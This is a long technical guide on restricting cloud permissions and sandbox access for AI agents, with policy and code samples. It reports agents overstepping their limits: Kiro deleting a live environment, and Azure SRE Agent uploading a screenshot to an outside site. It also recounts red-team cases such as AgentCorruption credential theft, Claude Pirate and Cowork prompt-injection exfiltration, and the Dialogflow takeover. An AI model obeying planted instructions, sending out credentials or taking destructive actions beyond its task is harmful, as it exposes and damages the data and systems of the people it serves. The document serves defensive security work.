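When a request passes through a VPC endpoint, AWS attaches the endpoint's identifier, which the caller can't forge. The policy denies every S3 request that doesn't carry the identifier of the company's endpoint. A request from the thief's laptop has no identifier, which AWS treats as a mismatch, so S3 refuses it. The sales-report code still works because its requests go through the endpoint.

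The statement also applies to presigned URLs that hostile code makes with the role's credentials, so these links fail when an outsider opens them from elsewhere. A legitimate download link for the sales manager would also fail if signed with those credentials, so the agent program should sign it under its own role.

This works equally well when the agent program gives each session separate credentials for one customer. In the earlier example, a two-minute job left behind credentials that worked for another thirteen minutes. If the storage role's policy contains this statement, those credentials can't be used to access S3 from outside the VPC during those thirteen minutes either. The agent program can still request credentials from anywhere, because the denial covers only S3.

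If the company encrypts its files with its own keys, the denial should cover only S3 actions. S3 contacts the key service on the role's behalf, and that request doesn't come through the company's endpoint. A denial of all actions would block it and make the files unreadable, unless the policy exempted requests that AWS services make.

Any machine that uses the same endpoint can still use the credentials, so the interpreter should have its own VPC, or at least an endpoint that other systems don't share. The method also isn't available in Sandbox mode, where requests don't pass through an endpoint that the customer owns.

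A similar condition can go in the bucket policy, where it would restrict every identity's access to the files, not only this role's. It would also stop the sales manager from uploading the spreadsheet through a browser. The role's policy is the better place for the condition when other people and programs need the same bucket.

### Requests that AWS makes for the customer

Together, these policies make up what AWS calls a data perimeter. They allow a request only if the identity, the bucket and the network all belong to the company. Upwind, a cloud security company, found two ways around such a perimeter in 2026, both through AgentCore.

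Hosted agents that check web login tokens publish a few details about their login service, which anyone can read without logging in. Upwind found that these details were readable even through a VPC endpoint whose policy denied everything. An outsider could therefore hide instructions in the details published by an agent in their own account, and hostile code inside the network perimeter could read them. AWS's activity logs didn't record the requests. AWS made endpoint policies apply to these requests on 27 April 2026 and said it had found no sign of misuse. Customers didn't have to do anything.

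The other route is still open. When someone creates or changes a hosted agent of this kind, AgentCore contacts the web address of its login service to check it. AWS makes that request from its own network, so the customer's endpoint policies, security groups and lookup filters don't apply. Hostile code that can change an agent's settings can put about 5 KB of data at a time into the address, and AgentCore will deliver it. AWS says this is standard behaviour for this type of login and is by design. According to Upwind, AWS is considering new conditions that would let customers restrict it.

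The code needs permission to create or update hosted agents, which AWS doesn't grant by default. The sales-report interpreter's role would block this because it can only read and write files, and so would its VPC, which has no route to AgentCore. The risk is greater for a coding agent whose job includes deploying other agents. Upwind recommends giving these permissions only to deployment tools and watching the logs for an agent whose login address changes every few seconds. The logs record these changes, but not the requests in the other direction.

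## What happened when agents ran under roles that were too broad?

Until at least June 2026, AWS's default roles gave agents a lot of access to one another, though not permission to change each other. Researchers at Unit 42 and at the security company Zenity separately showed that an attacker who controlled one agent could use that access against the others, and Unit 42 found a similar default at Google. These were all demonstrations, but Amazon had a real outage in December 2025 while its coding agent Kiro was working under a role that allowed more than Amazon had intended.

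### The role that AWS's starter toolkit created

AWS's starter toolkit lets a developer deploy an agent with a single command. According to an April 2026 study by Unit 42, the command also creates a memory store, a repository for the agent's container image (a package of the agent's program and the files it needs to run) and an execution role. The developer can supply an existing role instead.

The automatic role covered much more than the new agent's own resources:

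| Permission | What the toolkit's role covered | What one agent normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write memory | Every agent's memory | Its own memory |
| Run code | Every code interpreter | The interpreter it uses, if any |
| Download container images | Every image in the account, including those of unrelated systems | Its own image |
| Invoke hosted agents | Every agent | None, unless it works with other agents |

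The memory permission was hard to abuse on its own, because a request has to include the memory store's identifier, which ends in random characters. But Unit 42 used the image permission in one agent's role to download another agent's image, and found the memory identifier in a file inside it. With that identifier, an attacker could read the other agent's conversations or plant false ones.

Suppose a company uses the toolkit to deploy a public chatbot for customers and an internal agent that answers employees' questions about pay. Nobody can reach the pay agent from the internet, but an attacker who takes over the chatbot can download the pay agent's image, find the identifier and read what employees have asked.

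Permission to run code in every interpreter also weakens the limits on each one. Suppose the sales-report interpreter has a role that covers one folder and a VPC with no route to the internet. An attacker who controls the chatbot can submit code to that interpreter and have it open the spreadsheet. AgentCore returns the output to whoever submitted the code, so the figures reach the chatbot without passing through the VPC's firewall. If the chatbot has internet access, the attacker can then send the figures anywhere. The interpreter's narrow role still keeps the attacker out of other folders.

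Unit 42 demonstrated the image download and found the identifier, but described the later steps only as things an attacker could do. In June, Torkura (2026) reproduced all four exposures in *AgentCore or AgentSore*.

Unit 42 had reported the role to AWS on 17 November 2025, the same day as the DNS leak. AWS said the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It told Unit 42 that the automatic roles have "a flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing. Torkura's experiment shows that the role stayed broad.

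### From one public chatbot to every agent in the region

Unit 42 began with an agent that the attacker already controlled. Researchers at Zenity Labs showed that one message to a public agent could be enough to obtain the agent's role, an attack they call AgentCorruption.

The researchers targeted an agent, such as a customer-support chatbot, that had a tool for fetching web addresses or running commands. They told it to contact the metadata service, which returned the role's temporary credentials. According to Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, the researchers copied the credentials to their own machine and sent all later requests directly to AWS. Someone watching the chatbot's conversations would have seen only one odd message.

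The credentials gave access to the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region because the role had these permissions:

| Permission | What it gave the researchers |
|---|---|
| `logs:DescribeLogGroups` | The other agents' identifiers |
| `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeAgentRuntime` | A way to send requests to those agents |
| Broad access to the container registry | The agents' images, including their code and any secrets inside |
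| `bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents` | Stored conversations |
| Writing and deleting memory | Control over what an agent remembers |
| `bedrock-agentcore:GetResourceApiKey` and `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` | Keys for services connected to the agents |

This role's permission to list log groups supplied the identifiers that the researchers needed to invoke other agents, much as the container image supplied the memory identifier in Unit 42's study. An identifier that is hard to guess gives little protection if the role can look it up. A developer reviewing the role would probably overlook this permission, since it doesn't allow reading the logs.

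The keys for connected services could have extended the damage beyond AWS. Eswar notes that these keys were meant for the agents' tools, not the agents themselves. An attacker who obtained the key to a company's customer database, for example, could still use it after the agent's temporary credentials expired.

In Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), the researchers planted instructions in an agent's memory that made it keep forwarding its conversations to an outside address after the original access had ended. This resembles the altered script in the S3 bucket, which the next session would fetch and run. After such an attack, a company therefore has to check its agents' memories as well as replace their credentials.

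AWS's changes came in two stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the attack to AWS |
| 14 February 2026 | New agents start accepting only token-based requests to the metadata service |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity observes that AWS has narrowed the default role |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity publishes its findings and presents them at a conference in Toronto |

The February change was only a partial fix, because an agent that can run commands can still request a token, and the default role could still reach the other agents.

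The date of the final fix is uncertain. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* puts it in September, while *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a range from June to the end of September. Either way, AWS took at least five months after Zenity's report to narrow the role. Spcnet.it found no evidence that criminals had used the attack in the meantime.

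The narrower role can no longer invoke other agents freely, read their conversations or retrieve secrets at will. Neither Eswar nor Spcnet.it mentions a change to the permission for downloading images, so customers should check that one themselves. They should also check any role they created before the narrower one was introduced, because it belongs to their account and probably keeps its old permissions until they edit it.

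AWS doesn't regard AgentCorruption as a vulnerability. As it had told Sonrai Security, it says that access to the role's credentials is expected, and it adds that reaching another account requires explicit authorisation. This is a weak defence of the role's permissions, because AWS chose them. AWS's own rule is that a role should have no more privileges than its callers. Anyone on the internet can invoke a public chatbot, so under that rule the chatbot's role should have had access to almost nothing.

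### A similar default at Google

Unit 42 reported a similar problem in 2026 with Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and hosting AI agents. Programs on Google Cloud run under a service account, which serves the same purpose as an AWS execution role. By default, an agent on Vertex AI ran under a service account that could read all the stored files in the customer's project, Google's grouping of a customer's resources.

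For an agent like the one that writes the sales report, this default would be worse than the toolkit's role, which let an attacker reach files only through other agents and interpreters. The Google account could open files directly, so an agent that needed one spreadsheet could read every spreadsheet in the project.

Google's response was similar to the one AWS gave Unit 42. It revised its documentation and advised customers to run their agents under their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs.

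### Damage without an attacker

No attacker was involved in Amazon's Kiro outage, which lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times. Amazon blamed the engineer's access role and says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, which supports Amazon's view that the permissions were at fault. But an engineer would probably have known not to repair a live service by deleting it. A role can be too broad for years without causing trouble if the people who use it know what not to touch. Once an agent uses the role, that knowledge no longer protects anything unless somebody enforces it with narrower permissions or an approval step.

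According to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should at most inherit that employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for less. By Amazon's account, Kiro was using the engineer's own permissions, so it stayed within Garman's upper limit and still caused an outage. His advice to grant less is therefore more important than the limit. Kiro could have had a role that allowed it to change the environment but not delete it.

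Most protections against theft would have made no difference here. Kiro didn't send any data out, so a sealed network wouldn't have helped, and nobody stole its credentials. Zenity describes a similar case, PocketOS, which it classes as an agent misusing its own tools with no attacker involved, and warns that this kind of failure can wipe a production database just as an attack can.

### How the cases compare

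| Case | Entry point | Permission that mattered | Exposed or damaged | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's study of the toolkit, which it calls "Agent God Mode" (demonstration) | An agent the attacker already controls | Downloading every image in the account | Other agents' code and conversations | A warning in AWS's documentation |
| AgentCorruption (demonstration) | One message to a public agent | Access to every agent in the region and to stored secrets | Code, conversations and keys for other services | Token-only metadata requests, then a narrower default role |
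| Vertex AI (demonstration) | Code inside a deployed agent | Reading all the project's storage | The project's files | Revised documentation and advice to use a custom service account |
| Kiro (real outage) | None, since Kiro was doing ordinary work | Deleting a live environment | A cost-reporting service, for 13 hours | Peer review for production access |

The demonstrations show that these attacks worked, but not how often criminals try them. The only harm in the table came from an agent's own mistake. That may partly reflect what companies notice, because an outage is obvious within minutes, while someone using valid credentials to read an agent's conversations may leave few signs.

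In the three demonstrations, the damage also depended on what else was in the same account or project. If the company had put its public chatbot in a separate AWS account, the chatbot's role would have had no pay agent to reach there. Roles can't reach another account unless its owner allows it, so giving each sensitive agent its own account is good protection even against a badly written role. However, somebody has to manage the extra accounts and set up any access the agents need to share.

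### Do quick-start defaults need to be broad?

AWS presents "Instant Setup" as a benefit of the toolkit's automatic roles, and the case for it is reasonable. A developer trying out AgentCore wants the first agent to work. If the role is too narrow, the agent fails with an "access denied" error that a beginner may not know how to fix. In a test account with one agent and no real data, permission to read every agent's memory does no harm.

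Critics reply that developers don't replace these roles when they move to production. AppSec Labs, a security consultancy, points out that development teams are rushing to put agents into production and criticises AWS for answering Unit 42's findings with a note in the documentation. Torkura also says the toolkit's role ends up in production. Spcnet.it says it is a very common mistake to create broad, supposedly temporary roles that nobody tightens later.

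None of them gives a figure for how many production agents use the automatic role, and AWS is probably the only one that could easily count them. The claim is still plausible, because an agent with too many permissions works as well as one with the right permissions. A developer who sees no errors has no reason to open the policy and may never read the warning.

The case for broad defaults has a bigger weakness, which doesn't depend on how many developers keep them. The toolkit creates the agent's memory store and image repository together with its role, so it could limit the role to them. In Unit 42's test, the memory identifier began with the agent's name. If that pattern holds, the toolkit could write a narrow policy before it knows the random part of the identifier. For an agent named `sales_report`, the statement could be:

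```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock-agentcore:CreateEvent",
    "bedrock-agentcore:ListEvents",
    "bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:memory/sales_report_mem-*"
}
```

The toolkit's policy ended in `memory/*`, which matches every memory store. This policy ends in `memory/sales_report_mem-*`, which matches only the sales agent's. A beginner would notice no difference, because the new agent could still use its own memory. The developer would have to edit the policy only when connecting the agent to another agent's memory, which is a good time to think about permissions.

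In 2026, AWS narrowed its default role, accepting that a new agent doesn't need to invoke every other agent or read their conversations.

Some permissions are harder to predict, such as those for storage folders and connected services. AWS suggests using IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that reads the activity logs and recommends a policy based on what a role has used. A developer could let the sales agent run under a broad role in a test account for a month, then replace the role's permissions with the recommended policy before launch.

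The recommended policy covers only what the logs record. AWS doesn't log calls to run code in an interpreter unless the customer turns that on, so the policy might leave them out. It would also miss a job that the agent does once a year. These gaps cause errors that the developer can find and fix, which is much better than a broad role that fails silently. But the developer has to keep hostile inputs out of the trial, because if a hidden instruction makes the agent open the payroll folder, the tool will treat payroll access as something the agent needs.

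AWS is also previewing separate identities for agents that run under the same role, according to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*. The preview covers AgentCore. Customers can use these identities in their access policies and see in the activity logs which agent made a request. A company could then let each agent use only its own memory without creating a role for each. It would still have to write those policies, and the new identities would not narrow a role that allows access to everything.

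Madelein van der Hout, a Forrester analyst, told Observer that customers need independent ways to test a cloud provider's controls when the same provider also supplies the infrastructure. Outside researchers reported the broad default roles at both AWS and Google, which supports her advice. A company can run a simple version of this test by deploying a harmless agent with the provider's default settings, in an account set up like its production account, and checking whether it can read another agent's memory, download that agent's image or open files unrelated to its own job.

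## How do Google Cloud, Azure and the AI companies' own sandboxes set these limits?

The overly broad service account that Unit 42 found on Vertex AI belonged to the agent, but Google provides separate sandboxes for the code an agent writes. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* describes the agent runtime as a trusted environment for the developer's own program. An agent starts a sandbox for risky tasks, such as running a script it has just generated.

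In Google's standard sandbox, Code Execution, generated code has no cloud identity. According to Google's *Introducing Code Execution*, the code can't reach the metadata service, so it has no way to get credentials. Google tells developers that the agent's service account needs permission to create sandboxes and run code in them, but the code inside the sandbox doesn't get that permission.

Suppose the sales-report agent ran on Google Cloud under a service account that could read every spreadsheet in the project. Hostile Python in the sandbox couldn't open any of them, because the agent program would have to fetch the right one and send it in with the code. An attacker could still try to trick the agent into fetching the wrong spreadsheet, so the service account's permissions need narrowing too.

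### How the sandboxes compare

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also start their sandboxes without a cloud identity. They differ more in how files move and what the network allows.

| Sandbox | Cloud identity by default | How files get in and out | Network by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | None in the ready-made one; optional in a custom one | With the request (100 MB) or through S3 (5 GB) | Chosen by the developer |
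| Google Code Execution | None | With the request and response (100 MB each way) | None |
| Google Managed Agents | None, except tokens for attached folders | Attached Cloud Storage folders | None |
| Azure code interpreter sessions | None | Uploads (128 MB each) and downloads through an API | None |
| OpenAI shell tool | None | With the request or through a file service | None |
| OpenAI Agents API | None | With the request or through a file service | Open internet |
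| Anthropic code execution tool | None | Through a file service | None, and the developer can't add any |

Azure's sandboxes are called dynamic sessions, and each runs behind its own Hyper-V boundary, Microsoft's virtual-machine isolation. According to Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps*, the application uses a token from Entra, Microsoft's login service, to upload files, run code and download the results, and the code doesn't need the token.

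A developer who needs other software can supply a custom container image. Microsoft announced that sessions using such an image can use a managed identity, Azure's equivalent of an execution role, to reach other Azure services "in advanced scenarios". Hostile code in these sessions may be able to obtain the identity's credentials, as in AgentCore.

Azure, like AgentCore, relies on the application to make sure that customers can open only their own sessions. The application chooses an identifier for each session, such as the user's ID, and Azure reuses any running session with that identifier. The built-in sessions send no logs to Log Analytics, Azure's log service, so a company that wants to know what code ran has to record it in its own application.

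### Equivalent parts on the three clouds

Google's Managed Agents, a service that hosts both an agent and its sandbox, automatically limits the sandbox's storage access, a step AgentCore leaves to the developer. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, a developer can attach a folder from Cloud Storage, Google's object storage, and the sandbox then receives tokens that give access only to the folders in the agent's configuration.

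The sales-report company would need separate configurations for customers A and B, or would have to change the folder for each request. Google says developers can override configurations at runtime, which may be enough to do that. The company would also have to give each customer a separate environment, because agents that use the same environment identifier share its files.

Developers can also build this kind of limit themselves on any of the three clouds. The names differ, and the parts don't match exactly.

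| Purpose | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for running code | Execution role | Service account | Managed identity |
| Source of its credentials | Metadata service | Metadata server | Instance Metadata Service |
| Limit to one folder | Prefix in the permissions policy | Condition on the object's name | Condition on the file's path |
| Narrower access for one task | Session policy | Credential Access Boundary | Shared access signature |
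| Private route to storage | VPC endpoint | Private Google Access or Private Service Connect | Private endpoint |
| Barrier around the company's data | Endpoint policy combined with role and organisation policies | VPC Service Controls perimeter | Network security perimeter |

The providers differ most in the last row. An AWS customer builds the barrier from conditions in several policies, while a Google customer draws a service perimeter around a set of projects and lists the services to protect. Google's version is easier to understand, but it protects nothing if the code runs outside the perimeter.

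An Azure private endpoint connects to one storage account, so it is narrower than an AWS gateway endpoint, which by default allows requests to any bucket in the region.

### Working from a file store

OpenAI and Anthropic run their sandboxes on their own infrastructure, where the customer's cloud roles don't exist. Anthropic's is the strictest. Its *Code execution tool* describes a container that has no internet access and receives files through Anthropic's file service.

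The sales report would work like this:

1. The company's application fetches the spreadsheet from its own bucket and uploads it to the file service, which returns an identifier.
2. The application sends the manager's request to Claude, Anthropic's model, with that identifier.
3. Anthropic puts a copy of the spreadsheet in the container, and Claude writes and runs the Python there.
4. The Python saves the report in a designated output folder, and Anthropic returns an identifier for it.
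5. The application downloads the report and saves it in the bucket.

Hostile code in the container finds no credentials and no other spreadsheets. It works on a copy, so it can't damage the original or replace a script that the next session will run. It can still put false figures in the report or hide instructions in it for the next agent that reads it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a harmful prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the AWS keys on the employee's computer and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's defences against hidden instructions had nothing unusual to detect. If Claude had been running in a container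 without the keys, it would have had none to send.

However, the file service doesn't separate the company's customers from one another. Anthropic ties containers to a workspace, which is a division of an Anthropic account, and an application can reuse a container for 30 days. If the sales-report company serves customers A and B from one workspace, its application must track which container belongs to which customer, as it would with AgentCore sessions.

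The same design rules out a lot of useful work:

- **Large files.** A 2 GB sales history would take at least twenty requests to send to Google's sandbox, given the 100 MB limit in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Code Execution*. The sandbox has 1.5 GB of memory by default, according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution quickstart*, so the code couldn't load the whole file at once either. Anthropic's container has 5 GiB of disk space, which AgentCore's largest permitted file would almost fill.
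- **Searching for data.** If the code discovers that it needs last year's figures, it can't look for them. It has to stop, and the application has to fetch them.
- **Live systems.** The code can't query a database or update a customer record.
- **Unusual software.** Anthropic's container and Google's Code Execution have fixed sets of packages, and the code can't install others.
- **Long calculations.** Azure stops each run after 220 seconds, while an AgentCore session can last eight hours.

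Anthropic makes a similar point about the sandbox in claude.ai, its chat application, where the possible damage is minimal "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do". That sandbox seems sufficient for the monthly sales report, because the code needs one spreadsheet and common packages, and the application already has the file's location. A company whose rules forbid copying the spreadsheet to an AI provider would need a sandbox in its own cloud.

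### What the network settings allow

Two OpenAI products have opposite defaults for outbound access. OpenAI's *Shell* guide describes a tool that lets models run commands in a hosted container, which starts without outbound access. To allow access, an administrator must approve a list of domains for the organisation, and the developer must then name the permitted domains in the request. A request that names a domain outside the organisation's list fails.

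For its newer Agents API, OpenAI allows outbound access unless the developer restricts it or turns it off. A company that moved the sales-report agent from the shell tool to this service could therefore expose customers' figures to the internet without changing its Python. OpenAI's example of a report job turns the network off. The safest option is probably a saved template with the network disabled, because a session that uses the template can't loosen its network policy.

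The Agents API's restricted setting accepts up to 100 exact host names, with no wildcards. If a site redirects to another address, both need an entry. Listing each host is tedious, but it avoids accidentally approving every site under a large company's domain.

Both OpenAI products can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. With the shell tool, the code gets only a placeholder for a key, and a separate program inserts the real value when a request goes to the approved domain. Hostile code can't copy the key, but it can still use it on that domain while the container runs. Generated code can, however, read ordinary environment variables in the Agents API.

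Azure's built-in sessions have a single on/off setting for outbound traffic. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps (preview)* lists it as disabled by default and warns that enabling it gives the code internet access. A developer who needs one weather service therefore has to allow all outbound traffic, as Microsoft did in a sample travel agent that fetches forecasts from inside a session. Some Azure customers have stricter controls. An error message posted on Microsoft's question-and-answer site shows Azure rejecting a domain list for OpenAI's shell tool because the organisation's policy had disabled network access for containers.

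Google's Code Execution has no network access, but developers who bring their own container can enable internet access with one setting. The sample template in Google Cloud's *Custom container sandbox overview* turns this setting on, so a developer who copies the template gets a sandbox with internet access.

Google Cloud's *Configure VPC Service Controls and Private Service Connect with sandboxes* describes how a company can instead send the sandbox's traffic through its own VPC and restrict it there, much as on AWS. In this setup, Google disables public DNS lookups to stop code from hiding data in them. An AWS customer has to add DNS Firewall for the same protection. The drawbacks are that the project must be inside the VPC Service Controls perimeter before anyone creates the sandboxes, and that Google doesn't offer request and response logging for resources the perimeter protects.

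### An approved address that anyone can use

Anthropic's developer tool has no network access, but by October 2025 the code sandbox in claude.ai had limited access. By default, it could reach a short list of domains, mostly for installing packages. The list also included Anthropic's own API.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that this was enough to steal data. A user asked Claude to summarise a document containing hidden instructions. Claude followed them, saving the user's most recent conversation to a file and generating code that uploaded it to Anthropic's file service with the attacker's key. The service put the file in the attacker's account, as it would for any customer with a valid key. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the code could make several.

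The attack required the sandbox to have network access, which was on by default for certain plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. The victim also had to give Claude the hostile document, and Claude had to follow the instructions in it. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts before he found a version that worked reliably.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, treating it as a model safety issue, but said on 30 October that such vulnerabilities were in scope. Rehberger had the better argument, because the sandbox could have blocked the upload whatever the model did. He proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

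The weakness appeared again in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days after its release, the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account. PromptArmor said Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but hadn't fixed it.

Anthropic confirmed the problem in its 2026 account of how it contains Claude, and described a fix for Cowork. A proxy, a program that handles outgoing traffic, now checks every request to Anthropic's API and passes only those with the token issued to that session, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. This works much like an AWS endpoint policy that blocks links signed by outsiders.

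The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. This location means it may fail if hostile code gains full control of the machine. Anthropic's description covers Cowork, so claude.ai's sandbox may not protect confidential files in the same way. Rehberger notes that claude.ai users can disable network access or approve only specific domains, and that other sites on the default list might allow similar attacks.

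Anthropic concluded that approving a domain should be treated as a "capability grant", because the code can then use every function available there. OpenAI similarly tells developers to approve only domains that attackers can't use to receive data, but the sample list in its shell guide includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

### One environment shared by a whole project

Rehberger's attack crossed from one customer's account to another's. In July 2026, the security company Varonis reported a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that let someone who could edit one chatbot take over others in the same project. Companies use Dialogflow CX for customer support, financial services and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026).

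Developers can add Python to a Dialogflow chatbot in Code Blocks. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all the chatbots in a project that had Code Blocks ran them in one shared, Google-managed environment. The code could change the environment's files, including the one that ran every Code Block. Researchers replaced that file, and their version then ran for the other chatbots too.

Suppose a company has one chatbot that gives shop opening hours and another that handles billing, both using Code Blocks. A contractor has permission to edit only the first. By adding a Code Block to it, the contractor could read customers' conversations with the billing chatbot and make that chatbot ask them to re-enter their passwords.

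Agents in the same project weren't isolated from each other. Narrowing the chatbots' service accounts wouldn't have fixed this, because the hostile code read the conversations directly from the environment where it ran. AgentCore avoids this problem by giving each session its own virtual machine.

The environment also had unrestricted internet access and sat outside the customer's service perimeter, so a company that had set up VPC Service Controls could still lose data through it. The environment's metadata service returned a token for a Google-owned service account. Varonis considered the direct risk small because that account had few privileges.

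The attacker needed the permission `dialogflow.playbooks.update` on one chatbot that used Code Blocks, which limited the likely attackers to insiders and people with a stolen developer account (The Hacker News, 2026). The same article notes that the permission looks like a right to edit content but in effect lets its holder run code. An administrator might reasonably give it to somebody who writes a chatbot's replies, without realising that this person could run Python.

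Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed it in June. Neither company knows of any real attack, but customers would have had trouble noticing one, because Google's logs didn't record the replaced file and an attacker could restore the original Code Block while the altered file kept running. The logs do record edits to a chatbot, so Varonis and Google advise customers to look for unexpected edits.

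Google has a safer design for running untrusted code on Cloud Run, the service that also ran Dialogflow's Code Blocks. IT Brief New Zealand describes sandboxes that can't reach the metadata server or, by default, the internet. Each can read its container's files but not change them, and Google discards anything the code writes once the code finishes. Code in such a sandbox couldn't have left an altered file for the next chatbot to run.

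## Can code work on data without holding cloud credentials?

Most of the AI companies' sandboxes start without a cloud identity, and an AgentCore code interpreter can also run without a role. The code still needs data, so a program outside the sandbox has to supply the files or make the requests for it, and there are four common ways to do this. Some services also offer mounted file systems, which make remote storage look like a local folder.

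| Arrangement | What the code holds | What hostile code can still do | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files in and out | Copies of the files | Falsify the results, or send the copies wherever the network allows | Large files and searching for data |
| Presigned URLs | Links to named files | Use the links, or pass them on, until they expire | Many small files and searching for data |
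| Broker | Answers from fixed functions | Misuse the answers, and call the functions if it can reach them | Questions nobody planned for |
| Credential-adding proxy | A placeholder, or nothing | Make any request the proxy approves | Services that authenticate in unusual ways |
| Mounted folder on AWS | The files and a role's credentials | Use the role, and change any file it may write | Little, but the company must set up the storage |

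### Copying files in and results out

AWS's *Write files to a session* gives a sample program that puts a data file and a script into a session, runs the script and stops the session. For the sales report, the steps would be:

1. The agent program reads November's spreadsheet from the bucket under its own role.
2. It starts an interpreter session and writes the spreadsheet and the model's Python there.
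3. It runs the Python, which saves the report on the sandbox's disk.
4. It copies the report out, stops the session and saves the report in the bucket.

The agent program should choose the report's name in the bucket. If it accepts a name from the code, hostile code can use the program's write permission to replace another file.

Hostile code can still read the spreadsheet, so the network limits matter, even when there is no attacker. In August 2026 Microsoft described a mistake by its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition site it found on the internet. It was only a test image, but the agent could have uploaded a customer's data in the same way.

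Every file also has to pass through the agent's own machine, and large files exceed the request size limit unless the program splits them. As with Anthropic's container, the code can't look for more data by itself.

### Links to named files

With presigned URLs, the data goes straight from S3 to the sandbox. The agent program signs a link for each file the code needs:

```python
link = s3.generate_presigned_url(
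    "get_object",
    Params={"Bucket": "agent-files", "Key": "sales-input/north/2026-11.csv"},
    ExpiresIn=900)
```

The agent program signs an S3 link that lets anyone who has it read one file for 900 seconds. It signs a second link for uploading the report, then puts both in the sandbox, where the Python code uses them like ordinary web addresses. S3 treats each request as if the agent program had made it, so the interpreter needs no role. Code in a sandbox can send data out through an outsider's links, but here the company signs the links and chooses the files.

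The program should add signed links after the model has written the code, as it would with credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) also advises removing signed links from logs.

Hostile code can pass the links to an outsider. They won't work on the outsider's computer if the program signs them under a storage role that denies requests that don't come through the company's VPC endpoint. The code can also replace the report repeatedly until the upload link expires. An ordinary upload link doesn't limit the file's size, so the code could store up to 5 GB of junk.

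Presigned URLs suit large files. Jinno's taxi analysis gave the code a role for a whole bucket, although the code read one known dataset and saved five results. If the dataset was a single file, six presigned URLs would have been enough. The server in *I built a Code Interpreter environment using AgentCore Runtime*, by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, writes small text files directly into the sandbox and issues presigned URLs for uploads.

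Signed links are awkward for jobs that read many small files. A job that reads 20,000 receipts needs 20,000 links, and a link signed with temporary credentials is often more than 1,000 characters long, so the list alone can exceed 20 MB. It's usually easier for the agent program to pack the receipts into one archive and sign a single link. The code can't use these links to list a folder, so someone has to know which files the job needs before it starts. A link also stops working when the credentials that signed it expire, so a long job may need new links.

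### A broker for the sales report

A broker keeps the files out of the sandbox and returns only answers. Sonrai Security recommends building one from functions in AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on request, and having agents call them through AgentCore Gateway. Each function runs under its own role, and the caller never receives that role's credentials.

Suppose the company has one sales file per region per month, covering four regions and three years, or 144 files. Each row includes a customer's name, the product, the price and the discount. With raw storage access, the interpreter's role would have this permission:

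```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::agent-files/sales-input/*"
}
```

The model would then write Python to open the right file and add up the sales. With a broker, a developer writes that part once:

```python
REGIONS = {"north", "south", "east", "west"}

def monthly_sales(region, month):
    if region not in REGIONS:
        raise ValueError("unknown region")
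    if not re.fullmatch(r"20[0-9]{2}-(0[1-9]|1[0-2])", month):
        raise ValueError("write the month as 2026-11")
    return totals_by_product(f"sales-input/{region}/{month}.csv")
```

The agent calls `monthly_sales("north", "2026-11")` and gets a short table of totals.

| | Raw storage access | Broker function |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes | Python that opens and totals a file | A region and a month |
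| The sandbox receives | Credentials for the whole folder | Totals for one region and month |
| A successful attack can expose | Every row of all 144 files | Totals, one region and month at a time |
| The manager asks which customers stopped buying | The model writes new Python | A developer has to write a new function |

In Sandbox mode, generated code can't reach the Gateway, so only the agent can call the function. A hidden instruction could still make the model request all 144 combinations. Since August 2026, AgentCore Gateway has let customers set rate limits for particular callers and tools, but even at ten calls a minute the model could request the whole set in less than 15 minutes. AWS also lets a request through if the rate check fails. A better defence is for the function to check the manager's region against their login, so the northern manager's agent can get only northern figures.

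### How a loose parameter restores the access

The two checks in `monthly_sales` are easy to drop. Suppose other departments want monthly reports too, and the developer makes the function more general:

```python
def monthly_report(folder, month):
    return read_csv(f"{folder}/{month}.csv")
```

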